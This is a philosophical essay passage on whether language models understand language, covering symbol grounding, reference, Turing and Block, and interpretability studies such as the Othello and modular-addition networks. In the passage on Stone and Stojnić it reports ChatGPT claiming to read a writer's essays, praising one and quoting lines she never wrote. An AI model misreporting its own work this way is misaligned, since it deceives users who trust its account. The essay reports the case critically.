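Some of Searle's critics agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. They think he doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means because nothing has ever connected the word with a hamburger for him. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, cooked or eaten one, or because someone described it in terms of things they already knew. So these critics propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, where it could learn by seeing and doing, as a child does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett and Margaret Boden have all endorsed versions of this robot reply at some time. The reply is a demanding form of the causal-history requirement. Its supporters concede that running a program isn't enough for understanding,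 but hold that a program with the right connections to the world might understand.

Searle thought that adding sensors would not produce understanding. Suppose a ticker tape in the room prints digits from a video camera, and the rulebook tells the man how to use them along with the Chinese characters. He doesn't know where the digits come from. He has more symbols to process and still doesn't know what any of them mean.

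Fodor replied that Searle had ruled out only one kind of link between a hamburger and a symbol, a man reading a tape. Other links might work, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which. Searle's answer also relies again on the man's ignorance, which is weak evidence about the whole robot, just as it was about the whole room. But Searle was right that adding a camera doesn't explain how symbols get their meaning. Defenders of the robot reply still have to explain why seeing and acting make the difference.

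### A dictionary in an unknown language

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how symbols that a system handles purely by their shape could mean things in the world without borrowing their meaning from the people who read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell his illustration in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Someone who knows no language at all has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word they look up leads only to more Chinese characters, however long they search.

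Harnad's solution is to ground some words directly. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, he explains that a word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the things it refers to. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. For example, someone who can recognise a shark and a hammer has a fair idea of a hammerhead shark before seeing one.

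So Harnad accepts that people can understand words for things they haven't experienced. An anonymous correspondent suggested to him that language models are like blind people, who know a lot about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad answered that blind people understand what they are told because they have grounded enough words in their own experience. A model that has only processed text has grounded none of its first thousand words, so on his view its words mean something only to us. He also doesn't think grounding is sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his later argument that even a robot with grounded symbols could lack the feeling of understanding.

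### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar worry to language models in 2020. In their story, two stranded English speakers on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its replies may fool them for a while. But if one castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult, Bender and Koller argue, the octopus couldn't give a suitable answer, because it has never perceived a coconut.

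Bender and Koller claim that a system can't learn meaning if its training data contains only linguistic form. Form here is the signals themselves, and meaning is the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. As Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, this is a claim about what a system can learn, so it doesn't settle whether the system's words refer to anything. It also doesn't rule out a machine that learns meaning from other kinds of data. Bender and Koller do predict that the octopus's use of language would eventually diverge from that of someone with something to communicate.

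The prediction has not held up well for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas a model's training text includes a great deal about catapults by people who have seen them, so these answers don't quite refute the prediction. But they do show that text carries a lot of practical information about things the system has never encountered.

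Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore describe a version in which the castaways might never notice the switch. Many people will still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing, but in this version that feeling is the only evidence, and no language model's performance could count for or against it.

### Words that come with a history

Suppose some ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants haven't said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the difference can't lie in what Luke knows about Peano, because the only sentence he has read about him was false.

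They explain the difference with a theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. Someone first names a thing, either in a kind of baptism or, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains, by describing it. Other people pick up the name and pass it on. Luke's word refers to Peano because it reached Luke through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano. Speakers can also rely on experts. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still means beeches by "beech", so they are wrong if they point at an elm and call it a beech.

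A language model's words come from the same speakers. If the model counts as a member of the community that uses the name "Peano", its word refers to Peano too, even though it has contact only with text. Mandelkern and Linzen claim to have shown that membership is the right thing to ask about, but not that models are members.

One reason for doubt is that Kripke required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Millière and Buckner describe several responses to this problem. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because it makes the model continue existing usage. Pepp drops the requirement, since people can pass on a name by mechanical repetition.

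Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. A screen shows him text, and he can send messages straight from his brain. He gradually learns to write competently and eventually writes about Peano. Most people would say that he refers to Peano. Harnad would presumably have to say that Izzy's words mean nothing to him, because he has never recognised or handled anything they refer to. That is hard to accept. However, we may be giving Izzy credit because he is human, and it is far from obvious that a person could learn a language this way.

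The argument from inherited reference is a good answer to the complaint that a model's words are no more about the world than the ants' trail. But it makes reference very easy. Luke refers to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him, so a model could refer to everything it mentions without understanding any of it. The argument therefore doesn't answer Bender and Koller, whose claim was about learning. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) tries to fill this gap by arguing that the ways people refer to things leave patterns in language, which training can turn into stable numerical relations inside a model. These relations could help explain how a model tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas, which inheriting the word "Paris" doesn't explain.

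### Feedback, images and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states could represent the world without anyone interpreting them. They take two conditions from theories of how brain states do this. The state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution, learning or training must also have preserved the state because it carried that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke meets only the first, so it can't be wrong about fire. Evolution preserved certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

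Language models meet the first condition indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote the text. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on posttraining. Developers adjust a model to give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how things are as well as on which words usually go together. Internal states that help produce true answers survive this process and so acquire the function of tracking the facts. The two philosophers also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text alone can be enough in rule-governed domains such as board games.

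Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, objects that posttraining mostly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations much as they were. He points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities with language before developers added this step. The objection is probably weaker now. In a later post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that further training has become increasingly central to what models can do.

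A more serious problem is that much of the feedback comes from human raters. If raters reward answers that seem true to them, the surviving states may track what the raters believe, even when the raters are wrong. This is less of a worry when the feedback comes from running a program or checking a proof. Wolfgang Stegemann, who commented on the post, objects more generally that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree, because they say their argument is about representation and leaves understanding open.

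Many current models also process images, and they can search the web or run code and use the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière think images are neither necessary nor sufficient for the contact with the world that the octopus lacked. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would link the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick, but it would have only recordings to work with, just as a language model has only text. This is close to Searle's point about the ticker tape, although they draw a different conclusion. On their account, what matters is whether a state survived training because it helped the system get things right. They see promising cases in recent robot systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects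 what the robot perceives and does with whether it succeeds.

Harnad has a stricter requirement. He would take a language model seriously if it were also an autonomous robot that could, over a lifetime, do what people do well enough to be indistinguishable from them. A model that recognises hamburgers in photographs but can't pick one up meets only part of this requirement.

### Contact with prime numbers

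Nobody has seen or handled a prime number. Numbers don't cause anything, so no brain state or network state can carry information about them the way smoke carries information about fire. If understanding required sensory contact with the thing understood, mathematicians wouldn't understand number theory. They do, so anyone who defends the requirement has to restrict or reinterpret it.

One could say that understanding abstract subjects doesn't require contact with the world. Piantadosi and Hill, whose view Millière and Buckner discuss, argue that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they lack clear referents, because a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. Mathematics looks like the best case for this view, since proofs consist of such relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, so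 something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world. Arithmetic has a version of this problem. Peano's axioms, in the form logicians usually use, are true of the ordinary whole numbers but also of other structures with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. But human mathematicians use the same axioms, and it isn't clear how experience with physical objects, such as handling apples, would determine which structure they mean.

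Harnad doesn't accept that the requirement lapses for mathematics. If it did, a model could understand number theory and still not understand hamburgers. In his blog post he calls mathematics a "purely syntactic subset" of language and says that one can carry out an algorithm without understanding what its symbols mean, if they mean anything. So a correct proof would not persuade him that its author understood it. His general account suggests that "prime" gets its meaning indirectly, through definitions that lead back to grounded words. For example, a child can learn what "prime" means from a definition after finding that twelve pebbles can form three rows of four but thirteen can form only a single line.

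This is plausible for primes, but the pebbles explain less as the mathematics becomes more abstract. The Riemann hypothesis is about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, and getting from counting to that function takes a long series of definitions. People who understand the hypothesis know how those definitions fit together and what follows from them. Experience with pebbles might help them recognize that "three boxes of twelve" calls for multiplication, but it is hard to see what that experience adds to their understanding of the hypothesis.

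The other option is to require participation in a practice. Inherited reference extends easily to mathematics, because a description can introduce a name. Someone defines pi as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, and other people take up the word. Lederman and Mahowald, whom Millière and Buckner also discuss, raise the problem that models seem to invent names for new things, such as parts of pictures they make from keyboard characters. Nobody had used those names before, so the models can't have inherited what they refer to. A long proof may also need names for objects nobody has mentioned before, but definitions in older terms can fix what those names refer to.

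In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt accepts the practice version as a general account of language. He distinguishes co-text, which is the text around a word, from the wider context in which people use language, including their behaviour and imagination. Understanding a text requires the wider context. Language models by themselves have only co-text, so in his view they don't understand, although patterns in co-text make up remarkably well for the missing context.

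For mathematics, Durt's requirement would presumably mean taking part in mathematical work, such as posing problems, answering objections and correcting mistakes. A model that works on a proof with a mathematician and repairs the steps that Lean rejects already does some of this. Durt could reply that the model only transforms co-text and that people supply the context. But much of a theorem's context is text (definitions, earlier proofs and criticisms of them), so a model misses less of it than of the context of "hamburger". A model may still have no reason of its own to care whether the theorem is true, but it isn't obvious that understanding the theorem requires one.

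## The view that understanding is what a system can do

A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions asks some questions, then some different ones, and is satisfied if the pupil can answer them all. She doesn't investigate how the pupil's words came to refer to things. Supporters of an ability-based account think she is right to be satisfied, because understanding fractions is being able to answer such questions. On this view, experience and contact with the world matter only if they affect what the pupil can do.

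### Turing's oral examination

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known version of this idea in 1950. In his test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Machines took longer than he predicted, but language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test, according to Millière and Buckner.

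The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, we could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. In practice, he wrote, we follow a polite convention that everyone thinks. He then imagined questioning a machine about its sonnet. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", the machine answers that the line wouldn't scan. Told that "a winter's day" would scan, it answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing noted that examiners already use such conversations to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

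Turing's reply anticipates the other minds reply to Searle. Both are about evidence, so neither shows that consciousness is irrelevant to understanding. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, also want to hold machines and people to the same standard. They admit that we have more evidence of a mind when we meet a person, who has a body like ours, but they doubt that a circulatory system has much to do with having a mind. Their doubt seems justified for understanding a sonnet's metre, but less clearly so for feeling pain.

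The weak point of Turing's test is that the judge can be fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people also use the test's name for a much stronger claim, that certain behaviour is logically sufficient for having a mind. Fooling a secretary clearly isn't sufficient for having a mind, so defenders of the stronger claim have to say which behaviour they mean.

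### Knowing how to go on

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that for most purposes the meaning of a word is its use in the language. He advised readers to look at when we say that someone now knows how to go on, and not to think of understanding as a mental process at all. In his example, a pupil learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and does well until 1,000, then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. Whatever went through the pupil's mind during the lesson, he hadn't understood "add 2" as we do.

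Language models do well when understanding is judged by use, but other parts of Wittgenstein's thought make it harder to conclude that they understand. He thought words have their use within a shared human way of life, and he remarked that we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think. His followers can still disagree about whether a machine that argues, jokes and corrects itself is enough like a human being.

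Daniel Dennett had fewer reservations. He distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. The first is to calculate what the electricity in its circuits will do, which is hopeless in practice. The second is to read its program. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, work out its best move, and expect that one. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if this third method reliably predicts its behaviour in many situations, and that there is no further question about whether the beliefs are real.

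Suppose Lean rejects a step in a model's proof because the model divided by a number that might be zero. Nobody could predict the model's next attempt by reading its billions of weights. But if you assume it knows why one can't divide by zero and is trying to finish the proof, you will expect it to treat zero as a separate case, and you have a good chance of being right. The same stance works for a thermostat that "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted this and thought a thermostat differs from more complex systems in degree, since it has very few "beliefs", all about one thing.

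Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue in *LLMs don't know anything* that language models are models and should not be treated as agents. A weather model, for example, helps us predict rain without knowing anything about rain. The comparison fits a network that only completes text. It fits less well for a system that reads an error message and chooses what to try next, although even there "chooses" may be only a convenient word.

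### What if things had been different?

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, proposes a more exact test of understanding than conversation or prediction, neither of which shows which abilities matter. As Chen and colleagues explain it, "seeing" how things are connected means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who understands why a kettle boils can say that twice as much water would take longer to boil, and that water would boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain. The test also includes knowing which changes would make little or no difference, such as painting the kettle blue.

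Woodward developed his account for causes, so it needs adjusting for mathematics, where nothing could have made 13 divisible by 3. But we can change a theorem's assumptions and ask what still holds. For example, someone who understands why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees can see that the proof relies on the surface being flat. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and the other two a quarter of the way around the equator from each other has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees.

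Alison Hills gives a longer list of abilities. She worked on moral understanding, which she takes to be a case of understanding why something is so (discussed in Dishaw 2024, *The Object of Moral Understanding*). On her account, someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, do the same in a similar case, and work back from a conclusion to the right reasons.

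### Hills's list applied to a proof

Suppose a model has produced Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof starts with any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors are all missing from the list, which means that no finite list contains every prime.

*Following an explanation.* We could give the model an explanation that contains a common mistake, the claim that the new number must itself be prime. The model should flag this claim as false, because multiplying the primes up to 13 and adding 1 gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Lean would also reject the false step if someone wrote it as code, but it can't follow an ordinary explanation, because ordinary explanations leave the routine steps to the listener.

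*Explaining it in one's own words.* Hills wants this requirement to rule out recitation, but it is a poor test for a model that has processed many versions of Euclid's proof and can paraphrase any of them. A theorem that nobody had proved before is a better test, because there is no earlier explanation of its proof to paraphrase. Even then, somebody has to compare the model's explanation with its proof, since the model could describe a plausible argument that differs from the one it gave.

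How strongly a finished proof shows that a model can draw a conclusion from reasons depends on how the model found the proof. If it made ten thousand attempts and kept the one that Lean accepted, it may not have seen that the reasons supported the conclusion. A fairer test is to give the model only the proof's central idea in a new conversation and ask what follows.

*Applying it to a similar case.* Every prime after 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Euclid's method, with a small change, shows that infinitely many leave a remainder of 3. If you multiply together all the remainder-3 primes on a finite list, then multiply by 4 and subtract 1, the result also leaves a remainder of 3. Numbers that leave a remainder of 1 always multiply to give another such number, so at least one prime factor of the result must leave a remainder of 3, and it can't be on the list.

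The same method fails for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. If the list contains only 5, multiplying by 4 and adding 1 gives 21, which is 3 × 7, and both of those primes leave a remainder of 3. There are infinitely many remainder-1 primes, but the proof needs another idea. A model that applied the method here without noticing the problem would have learned the pattern of the proof without the reason it works.

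A correct proof is evidence of one ability on Hills's list, and the others need separate tests. Someone can test them by asking the model questions, without looking inside it. Hills also requires that the person believe the conclusion and believe that the reasons explain it, which is a condition other than an ability. On Dennett's view, a model could meet that condition fairly easily. Others could replace belief with another internal state with similar content, as Chen and colleagues suggest for accounts that treat understanding as a kind of knowledge.

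A failed test can also be misleading, as two examples from Grzankowski and colleagues show. Models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", which is less surprising given that the word may reach the model as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. And many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know the story is about Noah.

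### Range matters more than level

Even by the standard of ability, a system that far surpasses people at mathematics doesn't necessarily understand it. Exceptional success isn't needed for understanding either, since a student who can explain Euclid's proof and say why it fails for the remainder-1 primes understands it without having discovered anything.

On this view, outperforming people at one task isn't enough for understanding. A chess program can beat every living grandmaster but be unable to explain to a beginner why a move is good, or what would change if bishops moved differently. Such a program lacks most of the abilities that Hills and Woodward require. Similarly, a model that proved a famous conjecture but couldn't identify which assumptions the proof needed would understand that proof less well than an ordinary graduate student who could.

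Superhuman results are evidence of understanding when they come from many different problems. Solving a new problem often means adapting an old method, which is close to Hills's test of the similar case, and a system that does this across several branches of mathematics has done it under many conditions. Solving problems and explaining the solutions usually go together in people, but experiments have found models that do well at one and badly at the other.

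### Going the whole hog

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the boldest current case for machine understanding. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans", with beliefs, desires, plans and knowledge. They deliberately leave consciousness out of their argument.

Their argument has two premises. The first is the observation that when you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. The second is that mental features come in networks. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, actions need intentions, and intentions involve goals. So anyone who grants that the model answers questions must also grant that it has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, unless they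 can say which of these steps fails.

Cappelen and Dever think we can observe that a system understands before we have a theory of understanding, though critics want the theory first. Biologists found frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we have some Mandarin speakers talk to her, without waiting for linguists to agree on what a language is. Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are excellent at detecting minds, and would put their success rate at well over 99%. We don't mistake refrigerators for thinkers, and ELIZA fooled people only briefly.

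That success rate comes from easy cases, since almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. People who judged those cases well may still do badly with systems that imitate people. Developers train language models on human conversation and then adjust them to give replies that people like, so the signs we usually take as evidence of a mind depend more on how the system was made than they do in other cases.

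*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) gives an example of how observation can go wrong. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "a stunning piece". When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. It hadn't retrieved the essays. Cappelen and Dever can reply that people bluff too, and that a bluffer has a mind. But an observer early in that conversation would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT understood her essays. A more specific question exposed the mistake, which favours tests like Hills's over first impressions.

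Stone and Stojnić also disagree with Cappelen and Dever about what meaningful output shows. They describe three claims that can't all be true:

1. Chatbots produce meaningful language.
2. Language is meaningful only if its producer intends to communicate something.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Emily Bender and her colleagues give up the first claim, and Cappelen and Dever give up the third. Stone and Stojnić give up the second, because people also produce meaningful words that they don't mean. If a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text intended for the doctor's child, saying "Don't forget the test at 4pm", the nurse has still received a meaningful instruction. In their view, a chatbot's sentence can therefore mean that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and be true, even if the chatbot means nothing by it. They object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's intentions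 would consist of, given that training rewards whole replies that raters like rather than success in getting a particular point across.

This weakens the inference from "the output answers my question" to "the model understood my question", but doesn't show that it is wrong. Understanding becomes a more attractive explanation when a model gives good answers to a long series of unexpected questions. Other positions make more limited claims. Grzankowski and colleagues would attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to models, which they think require little, but would be much more cautious about consciousness. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) defends only the claim that talking with a model is real conversation and not a simulation of one.

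### A table of every conversation

Ned Block's objection applies to any test of behaviour, however good. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he first improved Turing's test by removing the judge and defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

In a thought experiment by Ned Block, programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep that party's personality consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the second line. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for the hour.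 Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belonged to the programmers.

The table also already contains good replies to more demanding questions, such as a request to explain Euclid's proof or to say what would happen on a globe. The machine therefore passes Woodward's test and all of Hills's when people question it through a keyboard.

Nobody could build it. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation has 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

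(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

By the sixth sentence, the table would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms, which is roughly 10⁸⁰. Storing only one reply to each thing the other person might say makes the table much smaller, but 50 remarks would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. Even with only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, it would need 10¹⁵⁰.

Whether this answers Block depends on what supporters of the account are claiming. It doesn't if they define understanding as a set of abilities. Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. Similarly, a definition of "triangle" that included a four-sided figure would be wrong even if nobody could ever draw that figure. Supporters could amend their definition to exclude systems whose storage needs grow this fast, but as Block pointed out, that concedes that what happens inside the system matters.

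A determined supporter could instead accept that the table understands. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* argues in this direction, holding that an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it. Few people will easily believe this of a table, because nothing in it works anything out.

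Cappelen and Dever treat abilities only as evidence of understanding, and don't claim that understanding consists in behaviour. On this view, the size of Block's table matters a great deal. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, you suspect him, and the bare possibility of an innocent explanation doesn't change your mind. Similarly, a table covering an hour of open-ended questions would be too large for any physical system to use, so a system that copes with them must be working some other way. It might still lack understanding, but the table gives us no reason to think so.

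Block's other comparison is also a weaker objection to systems that find new results. He describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man looks like a genius, but he is only repeating their moves. A model that proves something nobody had proved before has no earlier proof to copy, though it may have borrowed every method it used, as human mathematicians often do.

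The definition therefore fails, but only narrowly. Block's machine shows that looking up replies someone else thought of doesn't amount to intelligence, however well the machine performs. Block denied that a mind must work like a human one, and said he would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology were very different from ours. He thought his machine lacked a "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles for learning and solving problems, but admitted he couldn't say much more about what that richness was.

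## The view that understanding depends on what is inside the system

Block couldn't say much about the "richness" of processing that his table lacked, but researchers can now look for something like it in real systems. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, step by step, how a network's internal activity produces its output. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use findings from this field to defend a model-based account. They treat understanding as seeing connections, and ask which connections a network's internal structure captures. A single model may capture them for one task and rely on memorised text for another, so Beckmann and Queloz don't give one verdict on all language models.

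### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz describe three tiers of understanding. The lowest, conceptual understanding, requires a single internal state that responds to the same thing under many descriptions. Their main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model in which Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. The pattern reached its highest levels only when the input involved that bridge, so it wasn't just a response to bridges or landmarks in general.

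Researchers call such a pattern a feature. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is usually a direction in this space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more active the feature is. The directions can overlap slightly, which lets a layer hold far more features than it has neurons but makes single neurons hard to interpret. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

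The middle tier is factual understanding, which Beckmann and Queloz call "state-of-the-world" understanding. It requires the model to link features in ways that match how things are. For example, a layer's weights can turn activity in the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction into activity in the "San Francisco" direction, so the model can use the bridge's location in the rest of the sentence. Some facts change while the model is working, so it must also be able to update its internal record of them.

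The highest tier, principled understanding, requires a circuit, which is a group of components that together carry out a general procedure. A network with a circuit for addition can work out a sum without having stored the answer.

### Probes and interventions

To find out whether a network represents something, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the network's internal activity as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

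score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activity numbers, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activity number by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. A positive score means that the feature is present. The probe learns w and b from labelled examples, and the choice of examples matters. If the positive examples all mention politicians and the negative ones mention no people at all, the probe may learn to detect people.

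A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network might not use it. Researchers test this by changing the network's internal activity and watching the output. When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet normally answered that it had none. When researchers forced its Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation and doesn't show how the model uses the feature in ordinary conversation.

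### The Othello network

A more precise test uses Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it no rules or picture of the board, only the label of each square played, such as E3 or D6. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all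 possible games. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, but slightly more complex ones were wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that the more complex probes were computing the board state themselves.

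To intervene, the researchers stopped the network partway through its computation and adjusted its activity until the probe's reading for one square changed. They then let the computation continue and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves the predictions included and legal moves they missed. Over 1,000 positions, predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, so the network couldn't have memorised what to do there. In those cases, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

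Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network records discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, not as black or white. Linear probes trained to detect this distinction were more than 99% accurate. They could also edit the network's board by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to its activity, which worked as well as the earlier method. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the study with seven language models, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA. These models recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and learned similar board features.

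Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares the network to a climate model. A classifier could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. They reply that linear probes can easily read the Othello board, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that editing the board changes the moves. The last point is good evidence that the network uses its board, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because changing the winds in a jet stream would also change a climate model's forecast. The experiments do establish that learning to predict the next item in a list can produce an accurate, working model of something the list never describes. Whether that is enough for understanding depends partly on what is supposed to be understood. The network tracks where the discs are, but it learned from random moves,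 so nothing in its training required it to represent what makes a move good.

### Addition as rotation

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers.

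The network learned to represent each number as a rotation. If a full turn is 113 steps, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, or 13 steps. Going all the way around the circle has the same effect as subtracting 113, so the network doesn't need a separate subtraction step.

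The network represents each rotation by its cosine and sine, and combines two rotations using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle of one step. For 55 and 71 this gives

(−0.997 × −0.692) − (0.083 × −0.722) = 0.75,

which is the cosine of 41.4 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by computing

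cos(w(a + b − c)),

which has its highest value, 1, when c is correct.

With one slow circle, the wrong answers 12 and 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 13. The network uses several faster circles, which widens the gap. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, one step turned the five main circles by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic angle. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5, and 12 and 14 score about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 29 and 110, score about 2.6.

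The researchers found this method in the weights and then tested it by removing parts of the network's output. Performance got much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but prediction error fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. This is much better evidence than a probe alone could provide, because it accounts for nearly the whole computation.

For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the answers and did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the rotation circuit grew alongside the memorised answers, with hardly any effect on the test results. Over the next 4,600 passes, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". It depended on a training penalty for large weights, or something similar. The penalty favoured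 the circuit, which needed smaller weights than memorisation did.

These results favour Dr Decode's view, since he or she would have seen the circuit forming for thousands of passes while Dr Benchmark saw no progress. A defender of the ability-based account can reply that the network didn't understand modular addition until it could do it, and that the growing circuit was only an early sign of that ability.

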